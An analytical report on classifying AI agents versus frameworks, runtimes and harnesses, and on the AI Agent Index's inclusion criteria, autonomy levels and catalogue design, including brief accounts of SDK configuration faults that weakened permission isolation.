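LangChain, a company that maintains several open-source packages for building agents, sorts them into frameworks, runtimes and harnesses. Its *framework*, also called LangChain, provides standard ways to represent models, tools and the agent loop. Its *runtime*, LangGraph, keeps long jobs going by saving an agent's state, resuming after a failure and letting a person step in. Its *harness*, Deep Agents, comes with built-in tools, prompts and helper agents. Both the LangChain package and Deep Agents are built on LangGraph.

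"Harness" here means something slightly different from the software around the model in one particular agent. Deep Agents is a ready-made harness that a builder can use in many agents. It still needs instructions and permissions, so it is closer to a framework with many built-in features than to a finished agent. LangChain itself defines harnesses as "batteries-included frameworks".

Other companies define these categories differently. LangChain lists the OpenAI Agents SDK as a framework, whereas OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) advertises a harness inside it that is "turnkey yet flexible". Some of this disagreement arose because the product changed when the April 2026 release added file tools, configurable memory and built-in support for sandboxes. "Runtime" also has two meanings. OpenAI uses it for the choice of where the agent loop runs and who manages its state,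 so it counts the Agents SDK as one of its runtimes.

Anthropic uses "harness" even more loosely. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* defines a harness as the loop that calls Claude and routes its tool calls, but also describes Claude Code, a finished coding product, as "an excellent harness". LangChain's list of harnesses also includes Manus, which Guo and colleagues class as a general-purpose agent. LangChain's *The open agent engineering ecosystem* applies "harnesses" to the company's open-source packages in general, including its frameworks.

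In *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, Harrison Chase of LangChain (2025) admitted that the lines between the three categories were blurry and that LangGraph was probably both a runtime and a framework. So a cataloguer can't rely on the maker's label and has to look at what the customer receives and what they still have to do.

| Kind of product | What the customer receives | What the customer still adds |
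|---|---|---|
| Framework, or library | Standard code for models, tools and the loop | A program, instructions, tools, permissions |
| Runtime | Saved state, recovery and pauses for a person | The agent that will run on it |
| Ready-made harness | A loop with built-in tools and memory management | A short program, instructions, permissions |
| Hosted harness | A harness running on the provider's servers | Configuration and any special tools |
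| Agent builder platform | Screens for assembling an agent | Configuration, usually without code |

Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents API are hosted harnesses. With Managed Agents, the customer defines an agent by specifying its model, prompt, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent loop. Programmers can send this definition in code, but customers can also describe the agent in plain language in Anthropic's web console, which makes Managed Agents partly a builder platform.

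Someone can also assemble an agent on a platform and later maintain it as an ordinary program. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced Agent Builder, a canvas on which customers dragged and connected the steps of an agent's work. A customer could embed the result in a website or, according to OpenAI's *Agent Builder*, download it as code for the Agents SDK. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop offering Agent Builder from 30 November, and it recommended the SDK for workflows that should continue as code. Agents that customers have exported as code can run without the platform, so they could remain in use after a catalogue removes its entry for Agent Builder.

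### Claude Code and its toolkit

Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025 as a finished agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Developers wanted to use the same machinery for other work, so Anthropic published it as the Claude Code SDK, later renamed the Claude Agent SDK. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes the SDK as "Claude Code as a library". This is nearly literal, because the SDK's packages include a copy of the Claude Code program, and both products run the same loop with the same built-in tools.

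The agent is hard to tell from the framework by code alone, but their defaults differ more clearly. The command `claude -p`, which runs Claude Code on a task without an interactive session, is an intermediate case. Anthropic recommends it to programmers who want the agent loop in a language the SDK does not support, so the finished product can also serve as a component.

| Default | Claude Code in a terminal | `claude -p` | Claude Agent SDK |
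|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Claude Code's own prompt | Claude Code's own prompt | A minimal prompt about calling tools |
| Starting permission mode | Auto | Manual | Manual |
| What decides on a risky request | A second model that reviews actions | Rules or an approval tool set up in advance | The builder's rules or code |

Anthropic tells builders that the SDK's minimal prompt leaves out the security and safety instructions in Claude Code's own prompt. The omission is sensible because most of the full prompt is guidance on coding for a session that a person is watching, which would compete with the instructions a customer-support agent needs. But a builder who never writes a replacement gets an agent with file and shell tools and no security or safety instructions in its prompt.

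The permission defaults are stricter in the SDK. In current versions, Claude Code terminal sessions start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. SDK programs start in manual mode and refuse any request that needs approval unless the builder has provided for it. Neither product is simply safer than the other. A safety finding about Claude Code with its usual settings would describe a different prompt and different approval rules from those of an agent another company built on the SDK.

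Anthropic's branding rules also separate Claude Code from the SDK. A company that builds on the SDK may describe its product as "Powered by Claude" but may not call it Claude Code or make it look like an Anthropic product. In a catalogue, Claude Code is therefore an agent, the SDK is a framework, and each product a company builds on the SDK is another agent. OpenAI has split Codex in a similar way, since its Agents API runs the Codex harness for other companies' agents.

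### OpenClaw, an agent without a model of its own

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It has tools and a lasting memory, but the user chooses the model, which can come from Anthropic, OpenAI, MiniMax or another provider, or run on the user's own machine.

Setting up OpenClaw takes no programming. Following its instructions, the user installs the package, runs an onboarding command that checks that a model is available and creates a workspace, and then sends a message to see whether the assistant replies. The download contains a harness, and the user completes the AI system by connecting a model. Two people who use OpenClaw may therefore have agents that differ greatly in ability and in how they respond to a harmful request.

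Descriptions of OpenClaw vary with what the writer wants to do with it. Guo and colleagues group it with open-source platforms that offer "extensible frameworks" for custom agents. The project invites users on its website to extend "the runtime" with plugins, but states in its documentation that "the assistant is the product". That last description seems best for a catalogue, because someone who never writes a plugin still has a working agent. Programmers can also extend plenty of other finished software, such as spreadsheet programs.

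Responsibility for how a copy of OpenClaw behaves is harder to assign, because the project publishes the harness, another company usually supplies the model, and the user grants access to accounts and files. OpenClaw's security guidance treats anyone who can change the configuration as a trusted operator. It also says that an installation is not designed to protect its users from each other, and advises against sharing one among people who do not trust one another. Trend Micro, which sells security software, attributes leaks of sensitive data from OpenClaw to misconfiguration. If so, the leaks came from how particular copies were set up, though a product that many people misconfigure may also have poor defaults.

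### Three tests, and where they disagree

Three tests could separate agents from frameworks: whether the product can act without further programming; whether it has a default purpose, tools and permissions; and whether an identifiable party is responsible for what it does. They give the same result for Claude Code but for few other products.

| Product | Acts without further programming? | Default purpose, tools and permissions? | Who answers for its behaviour? |
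|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | No purpose until the builder writes one | The builder |
| Claude Agent SDK | No, but a few lines are enough | Tools and permissions, but no purpose | The builder |
| Claude Managed Agents | Yes, once configured | No purpose until the customer sets one | The customer, with Anthropic running the loop |
| OpenClaw | Yes, once connected to a model | Yes, as a general assistant | Mostly the person who runs it |
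| Claude Code | Yes | Yes, for coding | Anthropic, and the customer for its own settings |

The programming test is the clearest, and it separates Claude Code from the SDK even though they share their code. Its weakness is that programming is getting easier to avoid. Anthropic now offers a routine that has Claude Code interview a customer and set up a new managed agent, so someone who can't program could soon have an agent built on almost any framework.

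Asking what a product provides by default helps with builder platforms, which require no code from the customer but contain no agent until someone configures one. Defaults are a less useful test for purpose than for tools and permissions, because general assistants have only a vague purpose until the user types a request, and it would be strange to exclude them for that.

Responsibility matters most after something has gone wrong. The Shanghai and Yuyao courts convicted people who had configured a service around someone else's model, and neither case depended on how much code the defendants had written. But sorting products by who is responsible puts OpenClaw with the frameworks, because responsibility for either falls mainly on whoever sets it up. That hides the difference a user would notice first, which is that OpenClaw works on the day it is installed.

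The most practical rule for a catalogue is to apply the programming test to the product as its maker ships it, and to record the answers to the other two tests as fields. This rule doesn't settle whether to include builder platforms, so that has to be decided separately. The AI Agent Index includes them.

### Faults that every agent inherits

Frameworks matter for safety even when a catalogue has no separate entries for them, because a fault in a framework $F$ can affect every agent $A$ that uses it, regardless of who built the agent or what it is for.

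The Claude Agent SDK had such a fault in its handling of settings files. By default, the SDK loads settings from the machine it runs on, including saved permission rules and project instructions. A builder can turn this off by passing an empty list to the `setting_sources` option. Anthropic considers this isolation especially important for deployed applications and systems that serve several customers. But according to Anthropic's *Migrate to Claude Agent SDK*, versions of the Python package up to and including 0.1.59 treated an empty list as if the builder had not set the option, so the settings files still loaded. Anthropic advises upgrading to a later version before relying on the option.

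Suppose the lease reader's builder used an affected version and passed the empty list. Suppose also that a colleague who uses Claude Code under the same account had saved a rule that allows it to edit files without asking. Because `dontAsk` mode still approves requests that match a saved rule, the lease reader could then alter the leases, though its own configuration lists only tools for reading. This could happen without a change to the model or a mistake in the builder's code. The same fault would add little to what the server keeper can do, because it can already edit almost anything.

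Anthropic gave no severity rating in its note and did not report any harm. The fault affected only builders who used the Python package and relied on this option. Even the fixed versions don't provide complete isolation. Anthropic warns that the SDK reads some of the host machine's configuration and stored memory however the option is set, and advises builders to give each customer a separate file system and turn off automatic memory.

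A large test suite can miss faults of this type. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, audited one release of their own open-source harness and found four defects that its 625 tests had missed. In one of them, the harness silently dropped a whole section of the user's configuration. Each test had checked a property close to the one that failed. This is a single harness, audited by its own developers, but the result helps show how an option in a widely used library could do nothing for many releases.

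Upgrading a framework can also remove an agent's safeguards. Version 0.1.0 of the Claude Agent SDK stopped using Claude Code's prompt by default, so agents that relied on that prompt for security and safety instructions lost them unless their builders restored them. The change was deliberate, and Anthropic listed it among the breaking changes, but a builder who upgraded without reading the list could have missed it.

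The provider of a hosted harness can fix a fault in every customer's agent at once, or introduce one. When agents are built with a library, each builder has to upgrade separately, so to tell which agents still have an old fault, an outsider needs to know which library and version each one uses. A catalogue of finished agents could record this in a field of each agent's row.

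## How the AI Agent Index decides what to list

The AI Agent Index is a catalogue of finished agents. Researchers at MIT, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and several other universities compile it from public documents and correspondence with developers. The first edition describes 67 agents as of 31 December 2024, and the second describes 30 agents as of 31 December 2025.

The list became shorter because its compilers made the inclusion criteria stricter, so comparing the two editions' totals doesn't measure how fast agentic AI is growing. In the first edition, Casper and colleagues advised compilers of later catalogues to choose between breadth and depth, perhaps by requiring more agency or more impact on society. Staufer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first edition, chose depth and kept only nine of the earlier fields unchanged.

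Both editions of the index name properties that a system must have to be listed. Neither defines "AI agent", because both teams consider the term too contested.

### The 2024 rule

Casper and colleagues listed agentic systems and left out language models and development frameworks, but if a framework was built around a qualifying "flagship system", they listed that system. Each named system got a single row. In their invented example, HelpfulAgent1.1 and HelpfulAgent1.2 share a row, and so do a HelpfulAgent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one that runs on GPT-4o. If a company replaces the model in its agent, they update the existing row.

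They also excluded several kinds of system that are neither models nor frameworks:

- unnamed agents that researchers had put together as baselines for a benchmark
- systems with one narrow job, such as proposing fixes for reported bugs
- research systems that were neither open source nor on sale
- open-source systems too old or too limited to compete when used off the shelf

To be listed, a system also needed meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web and follow instructions saved by the user. IBM's WatsonX did not meet this requirement in 2024. A year later, the index listed IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, a product for building business agents.

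Of the 67 systems that passed, 50 specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer's interface, and 18 came from academic groups.

### Four properties of agency

Casper and colleagues judged how agentic a system was using four properties from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023). Chan and colleagues consider a system more agentic the more of these properties it has and the more strongly it has them together. The accountant's spreadsheet repair shows all four to some extent.

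| Property | What it measures | In the accountant's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can reach a goal without being told how | "Find out why, and fix it" names no cells and no method |
| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world with no person in between | The agent writes to the workbook, but only after approval |
| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective | Every step serves to remove the error |
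| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach ahead | Each step uses the last result, but there are only four |

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks out the relevant papers, follows up their bibliographies and writes the summary. A more agentic system does all of this from the topic alone, so the user no longer needs to choose the papers and may not be able to.

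Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which corresponds most closely to directness of impact in their scheme. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but not agents. They also insist that calling a system agentic does not reduce its developers' responsibility. They use the word because they think developers do not fully control what such systems do.

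The four properties are matters of degree, so anyone using them to choose what to list in a catalogue has to decide how much is enough. Casper and colleagues asked only for a combination of them "to some significant degree". The properties also apply to "algorithmic systems" in general, and a trained model can have them as easily as a product can, so the 2024 edition needed a separate rule to exclude models.

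### Models in a catalogue of systems

Casper and colleagues worded the separate rule on models in two ways. In one passage they say they did not include "language models themselves", but the only models in their list of exclusions are those that are not agentic, with Meta's Llama 3.2 as the example. Under the second wording an agentic model could qualify, and the edition seems to contain some. Its example of a "universal" agent is OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, and its example of a robotics agent is OpenVLA, which its developers describe as a "vision-language-action model".

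OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, was instead admitted at the last step of the decision graph, which let the compilers include systems that did not strictly fit the criteria. They did this only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet deployed externally, such as o3 and Google's browser agent Project Mariner. They therefore waived the deployment requirement for o3, and they don't mention that it was a model as an obstacle.

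o3 may have looked like an agent because OpenAI describes it as a model that uses tools in its chain of thought, for example by searching the web or running Python while it works on an answer. But under Sun and colleagues' component test, the search engine and the software that runs the Python code belong to a system around o3, such as ChatGPT.

The first edition of the AI Agent Index left out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, because it was deployed after the cutoff date. Casper and colleagues give the same reason for leaving out OpenAI's browser agent Operator. This doesn't prove that R1 would otherwise have qualified, since a late date is the easiest reason to reject a system. But they did not group R1 with Llama among the models that were not agentic enough, even though DeepSeek released it as a set of weights with no tools attached.

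The second edition has no discretionary step, and none of its 30 rows is for a bare model. Whether a product counts as a model or a system still depends on how the compilers interpret the company's description. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduces ChatGPT agent as "a new agentic model", then describes a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access and connections to outside data. Those parts make it a system by the component test, and the Index treats it as one. The Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists several OpenAI models under "model specifications", from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, with a note that the selection changes as OpenAI retires older ones.

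Two other rows, "Claude" and "Gemini", could mislead a reader who sees only their names. Both are names of model families, but in the Index they refer to the chat applications.

### The 2025 rule

Staufer and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026. It replaces the general appeal to four properties with ten criteria in three groups. If $A$ stands for the agency criteria, $I$ for impact and $P$ for practicality, the rule is:

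$$\text{listed} = (A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge A_4) \wedge (I_1 \vee I_2 \vee I_3) \wedge (P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge P_3)$$

The sign $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". A product must meet every agency criterion, at least one impact criterion and every practicality criterion.

| Criterion | What a product needs |
|---|---|
| $A_1$ Autonomy | At least level 2 on a five-level scale |
| $A_2$ Goal complexity | Reliable ability to make three or more tool calls on its own, from a high-level request |
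| $A_3$ Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer, and a choice of tools |
| $A_4$ Generality | Ability to handle loose instructions and adapt across related tasks |
| $I_1$ Public interest | 10,000 searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars for an open-source project |
| $I_2$ Market significance | A developer worth at least $1 billion |
| $I_3$ Developer significance | A developer in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index or the Frontier Model Forum, or one that has signed either of two sets of safety commitments |
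| $P_1$ Public availability | Open to the public, not internal or in limited pre-release |
| $P_2$ Deployability | Usable off the shelf, with little configuration and no software engineering |
| $P_3$ General purpose | Able in practice to do general tasks, however its maker advertises it |

The agency criteria largely match Chan and colleagues' properties, but add thresholds. Goal complexity includes long-term planning, and generality includes underspecification. The property of directness of impact is split into two criteria, autonomy and environmental interaction, which is useful because a product can have either without the other. For example, a chatbot that works unsupervised but can only return text has no write access, while an agent with full access to a computer may have to ask permission before every click.

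The accountant's add-in would probably meet all four. In the repair, it made three tool calls without asking and a fourth after approval. It could also write to the workbook and handle many spreadsheet tasks. It would satisfy the impact group too, because Anthropic is a member of the Frontier Model Forum. But it would most likely fail the last criterion, general purpose, because Staufer and colleagues exclude agents that specialise in one domain, such as legal analysis. An agent can show generality by handling many kinds of spreadsheet task without being general purpose, since it may be unable to do unrelated tasks such as booking a train.

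The impact criteria favour large companies. A product has to meet only one, and the developer's valuation is among them, so any product from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google meets the requirement even if hardly anyone uses it. A small developer's product needs enough searches or GitHub stars. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that search counts also favour consumer products over business software. Claude Code easily meets the requirement, with 348,625 searches in its peak month, 50,700 GitHub stars and a developer valued at $183 billion.

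The compilers searched for candidates using the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one prompt, they asked for coding agents that could also take non-coding actions. They compared the results with other lists, including the index's first edition and a website with more than 600 products, and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. This produced 95 candidates, of which they kept 30. The paper names all the candidates but explains few of the rejections, so readers have to infer most of the reasons from the criteria.

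### Five levels of autonomy

The scale behind the first criterion comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name each of the five levels after the role left to the user. The accountant's repair could take place at any level.

| Level | User's role | How the repair might go |
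|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator: directs the work, with help on request | The accountant finds the fault and asks the agent only for the new formula |
| L2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | The accountant corrects two rows while the agent corrects the other two |
| L3 | Consultant: supplies knowledge and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks which column holds the right customer counts, then carries on |
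| L4 | Approver: steps in only for specified risks or when the agent is stuck | The agent asks only before it overwrites the four cells |
| L5 | Observer: can watch but has no part in the work | The agent repairs the workbook overnight and the accountant reads the log |

The repair as first described was closest to L4.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. In their example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same, and only the level of autonomy changes. At L1, the user decides what to read, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. At L2, the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit directly, the two divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At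 L3, the user can pause the agent, comment on its draft and ask for changes, but may be unable to take control or edit the text.

If an agent's autonomy level depends mostly on its harness and user interface, readers can't infer it from the model alone. That is a good reason to record the level in the product's row.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy, but it has little agency if a calculator is its only tool. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The calculating agent would meet the Index's first criterion but fail the third.

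Staufer and colleagues describe an AI system that just meets the Index's threshold as one that does "the majority of tasks independently" but relies on a person for critical decisions, wording they take from a 2025 paper by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They equate this with Feng and colleagues' L2, where the user and agent share the planning and the work, but it seems closer to L3, where the agent leads and consults the user.

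Level numbers from different scales are easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) on which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. If a catalogue recorded only "level 2", readers could not tell which scale it used.

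Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's internally built agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

Most products in the Index cover a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4. The user can take over its browser (L2), and the agent can ask for feedback (L3) but sometimes carries on if none comes (L4). Claude Code ranges from L1 to L4, depending on whether the user has it plan first or approves its actions in advance. Browser agents are usually at L4 or L5. Perplexity's Comet, for example, offers few ways to intervene once it has started. Because some listed products also work at L1, the minimum of L2 can apply only to the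 highest level a product reaches.

### Why deployability keeps frameworks out

Deployability is the criterion that excludes frameworks. For example, OpenAI's Agents SDK was one of the 95 candidates but was not listed, although it meets nearly all the other criteria. OpenAI is large enough to satisfy all the tests of a developer's importance, anyone can download the SDK, and programmers can use it to build agents for almost any purpose.

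The SDK would pass the agency criteria by the standard that Staufer and colleagues apply to builder platforms, even though a library does nothing until someone builds with it. They judge a platform by the most capable agents that customers can create on it, and a programmer could use the SDK to build an agent with write access that runs at L5. The SDK fails only the deployability criterion, which Staufer and colleagues say "distinguishes ready-to-use agents from development frameworks". The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page for the edition shortens this criterion to "works off the shelf". It is essentially the programming test plus a requirement that configuration be minimal.

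The 2024 edition had to name frameworks as a separate exclusion. On this ground, Casper and colleagues left out AutoGPT, OpenAI Swarm, Qwen-Agent, Beam, Dust, GumLoop, Lindy and Spell. Swarm was an easy decision because it was an experimental library for coordinating several agents and a forerunner of the Agents SDK. AutoGPT was harder to classify because it became famous in 2023 as a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop towards whatever goal the user typed, which sounds more like an agent than a framework. By the end of 2024, the compilers evidently saw it as a tool for making agents. It was a candidate again in 2025 but was still not listed.

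Casper and colleagues word the exception for frameworks inconsistently. They first refer to a qualifying "flagship system", but their list of exclusions mentions frameworks without a qualifying "flagship model". The difference could matter for Qwen-Agent, which comes from the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models. It arguably has a flagship model, but the compilers found no flagship system to list and left it out, which fits the first wording better. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page on the 2024 edition also uses "flagship system", so "model" was probably a slip.

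Several of the products excluded as frameworks in 2024 were not strictly frameworks. Lindy and GumLoop, for example, are builder platforms, because customers can set up agents in them without programming. The Index was admitting builder platforms by 2025, but it still listed neither product. They may have been too small to meet the impact criteria, and deployability is unlikely to have been the reason.

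Browser Use is hard to classify because the name covers both a framework and a finished agent. Programmers can download its open-source code and write their own agents, or customers can type a request into a chatbot that the company hosts. Under "user roles", the AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry describes someone using the downloaded version as the person who "architects and codes the agent", while a customer of the hosted version only operates it. Under "component accessibility", the entry lists "Open source framework". Browser Use could meet the deployability criterion because of the hosted version, and the code alone would probably not have been listed. The entry also takes its release date, January 2025, from the hosted version.

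### Why Claude Code is in and GitHub Copilot is out

Coding agents were common in the first edition. The second includes them only if they can do general-purpose work. On that basis, Staufer and colleagues listed Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, but rejected GitHub Copilot as a coding-only agent. Other well-known coding products, including Cursor and Devin, were also candidates but were not listed.

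Claude Code's entry in the AI Agent Index gives its advertised use as "Coding agent", but the Index places it in the chat category with Manus and ChatGPT. It does so because an agent that can write and run a short script can also do tasks other than coding, such as renaming a folder of photographs or comparing two lists of invoices.

But this argument applies to any coding agent that can run the scripts it writes, including GitHub Copilot in agent mode. The compilers may still have been right that people use Claude Code for a wider range of work. Their criterion, though, concerns what a product can do in practice, and they ran no experiments. They relied on documentation, demonstrations and, where possible, looking at the product through their own account. The decision on Copilot is therefore a judgement about breadth, and another team could reasonably have decided differently.

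### Platforms whose customers build the agents

The second edition divides its 30 products by main use into 12 chat applications with agentic tools, 5 browser-based agents and 13 products for enterprise workflows. Most of the enterprise products are builder platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce and Zapier Agents.

The AI Agent Index classifies Browser Use inconsistently. Its website lists Browser Use among the 13 enterprise products, but Staufer and colleagues count it as one of the five browser agents when they discuss autonomy. The published totals add up only if Browser Use is counted as an enterprise product.

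Including builder platforms makes it harder to say that each row describes an agent. Customers typically arrange triggers, actions and guardrails on a visual canvas. Eight of the 13 products offer AI help with this, and Staufer and colleagues rate that help at L1 or L2. Once a customer switches the agent on, an incoming email or a changed record can start it with nobody present, and the agent often runs at L3 to L5.

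HubSpot's Breeze Agents have different levels of autonomy during design and after deployment. A business customer designs an agent at L1 to L3 by filling in a prompt template and deciding which actions need approval, which is required by default. The finished agent can then operate at L5, responding to changes in the customer's data. Some of the design work would fall below the Index's minimum of L2, so the autonomy criterion makes sense only if it applies to the finished agent. Staufer and colleagues call that agent "a joint product of the platform and the business user".

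For a platform that lets customers build their own agents, the AI Agent Index describes the most capable agent a customer could readily configure, along with the platform's limits and default settings. Suppose customers could use a platform to build both a lease reader that can only read one folder and a server keeper that deletes files at night without asking. The platform's row would describe the server keeper, even if nearly every customer had built something like the lease reader.

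Recording a platform's maximum autonomy level is sensible for readers worried about risk, because it shows what the platform makes possible, but it is less helpful to readers who want to know what agents are doing now. Combining the maximum with the defaults can also produce a description that fits no single agent. For example, a row for Breeze Agents could correctly list both L5 autonomy and approval by default, but an agent that still waits for approval is not running at L5.

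If a company sold both ready-made agents and a builder for similar uses, Staufer and colleagues listed them in one row and recorded the most capable agent available through either. They kept products with different audiences separate, so OpenAI has one row for ChatGPT and another for its builder. In an appendix, they note that their analysis does not focus on the ready-made agents included in some business products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. A reader looking for 365 Copilot in Microsoft's row would therefore mainly find what customers can build in Copilot Studio.

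Some products have different names in the paper and on the website, which adds to the confusion. The paper lists Microsoft's product as "Copilot Studio", and the website lists it as "Copilot Agents". The paper lists OpenAI's as "AgentKit", which is a set of tools for building agents, and the website lists it as "Agent Builder", which is one tool in that set.

The first edition's description of what gets an entry has a similar problem. Casper and colleagues say that they created one entry for each "named and versioned system", but then explain that different versions share an entry. They may have meant only that a system needed a proper name and releases, unlike the nameless baseline agents they excluded. In practice, they created one entry per product name.

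Casper and colleagues acknowledged that agents can't be neatly classified, and warned against taking the existence of an index to mean that they can.

### Corrections and later editions

The compilers contacted every company in the second edition on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. Fewer than a quarter responded, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments, which the compilers worked into the published version. Anyone can still submit a correction through the Index's website. The peer-reviewed paper by Staufer and colleagues appeared in June 2026 in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

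No third edition seems to have appeared. In late August 2026, the AI Agent Index's *2025 Edition* page still showed the same 30 agents and 45 fields.

A fixed snapshot of this field becomes outdated quickly. One of the 30 rows describes Agent Builder, which OpenAI planned to stop offering from 30 November 2026. OpenClaw has no row. It first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, but became widely known only in early 2026, after the cutoff. It might well qualify for a later edition, since it is a general assistant that needs no programming to set up.

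## Why separate the layers, and the case against

The case for giving rows to finished agents, and not to models or frameworks, has four premises:

1. People can only count the rows of a catalogue sensibly if the rows are things of the same kind.
2. Different parties control the model, the harness and the deployment.
3. An agent's behaviour depends on its whole configuration, and not just on its model.
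4. People consult a catalogue of deployed agents to learn about things in use.

Testing whether behaviour depends on the whole configuration takes experiments that change one layer and hold the others fixed. Examples are enough to test the premises about counting, control and readers. Those premises hold up fairly well, but they do not justify leaving models and frameworks out altogether.

### One company, three correct answers

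Suppose a company has published safety reports for its two models, but not for its toolkit for building agents or the three products it sells. The share of its catalogue entries with a safety report depends on whether the catalogue lists models, toolkits, products or all three.

| What gets a row | Rows with a safety report | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the company has released | 2 of 6 | 33% |
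| Products only | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Models only | 2 of 2 | 100% |

All three answers are correct. Someone choosing between the products needs to know that none of them has a report, and someone studying how the company documents its models needs the 2 of 2. The 2 of 6 has no obvious use, and it can change even when the products' documentation does not. Releasing a third model with a report would raise it to 3 of 7, or 43 per cent, while splitting the toolkit into two packages would lower it to 2 of 7, or 29 per cent.

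A catalogue can avoid this problem without leaving anything out, as long as each row states what kind of thing it describes. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) presents a public database of this type. In March 2023 it had 262 entries: 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications. Some fields applied to only one kind, such as training emissions for models and monthly users for applications. The need to count is therefore a reason to label the rows, but it is a reason to exclude some of them only if readers are likely to quote the total and ignore the labels, which does happen.

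Even when a catalogue lists only one kind of item, a category's share can depend on whether items are counted equally or weighted by use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, classified 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. Tools that change something outside the agent, for example by sending an email, made up 36 per cent of the published tools but 65 per cent of downloads. Like the 36 per cent figure, the AI Agent Index's totals are unweighted, so each product counts the same however many people use it.

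### Who can change what

Staufer and colleagues traced who controls each part of several agents. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which it runs. HubSpot controls how its Breeze Agents are put together, but it relies on OpenAI's models and can't foresee every use of the agents. It leaves much of the design to its customers, who can't inspect the model.

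If a Breeze agent sent a client the wrong contract, the remedy might have to come from OpenAI, HubSpot or the business that set up the agent. A catalogue of models would name only OpenAI. The premise about control is convincing here, and most products in the Index also run on another company's model.

The case for separating the layers is weaker for ChatGPT Agent, because one company is responsible for every layer and a customer with a complaint doesn't need to know which one failed. Even so, OpenAI's models also run inside products that OpenAI doesn't control, including HubSpot's. A single row for "OpenAI's agent and its model" would leave nowhere to record those other uses of the model.

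### What readers want to know

According to Iyer (2025), in *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*, the first edition of the Index was meant to help users understand the agents they might meet and help auditors decide what their evaluations should cover. Both groups start from a product, and an auditor who had only a model's name would not know which tools to test or which actions need approval.

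But the same readers sometimes want to know which models and frameworks a product is built on. A buyer who hears of a serious flaw in a model will want to know which products run on it, and a list of products that doesn't name their models is no help. So the premise about readers is a reason to give rows only to deployed agents, but not a reason to drop the information about models and frameworks.

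### Thirty rows, three model families

The most serious objection to product rows is that they look more independent than they are. Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all of their 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Elsewhere they write "the majority", which is probably safer, since Chinese developers run their own models and five of the 30 products come from companies incorporated in China. A price rise, an outage or a decline in safety at one model developer could still affect many of the listed products at once. Stein similarly argues that an alignment failure in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it, and that one bad update could cause agents to fail together across a financial system.

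A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If $n$ rows fall into equal groups of $m$, the number of independent rows that would carry the same information is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how alike two rows in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than any other two) to 1 (identical). If the 30 products were divided evenly among three model families, $m$ would be 10. The products would then count as 30 independent observations with $\rho$ at 0, about 5.5 with $\rho$ at 0.5, and only 3 with $\rho$ at 1.

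The right value of $\rho$ depends on the field. The product company mostly decides whether an agent asks before it spends money, so two products on Claude may differ as much as any other pair. The tendency to follow instructions hidden in a web page probably varies less between products on the same model. If 20 of 30 products have some weakness, that could therefore be 20 separate failures or a single failure that 20 products inherited, and nobody could tell which without looking at the models.

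A regulator deciding what to examine first might find a list of three model families more useful than a list of 30 products. Staufer and colleagues note that this concentration around a few model families could make evaluation simpler. Product rows are still justified because a list of families would hide differences in the products' approval rules and tools, but the objection shows that the model field is essential. Nine of the 30 products let the user choose between model providers, so their model field has to hold a list.

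### When one company fits the model to the harness

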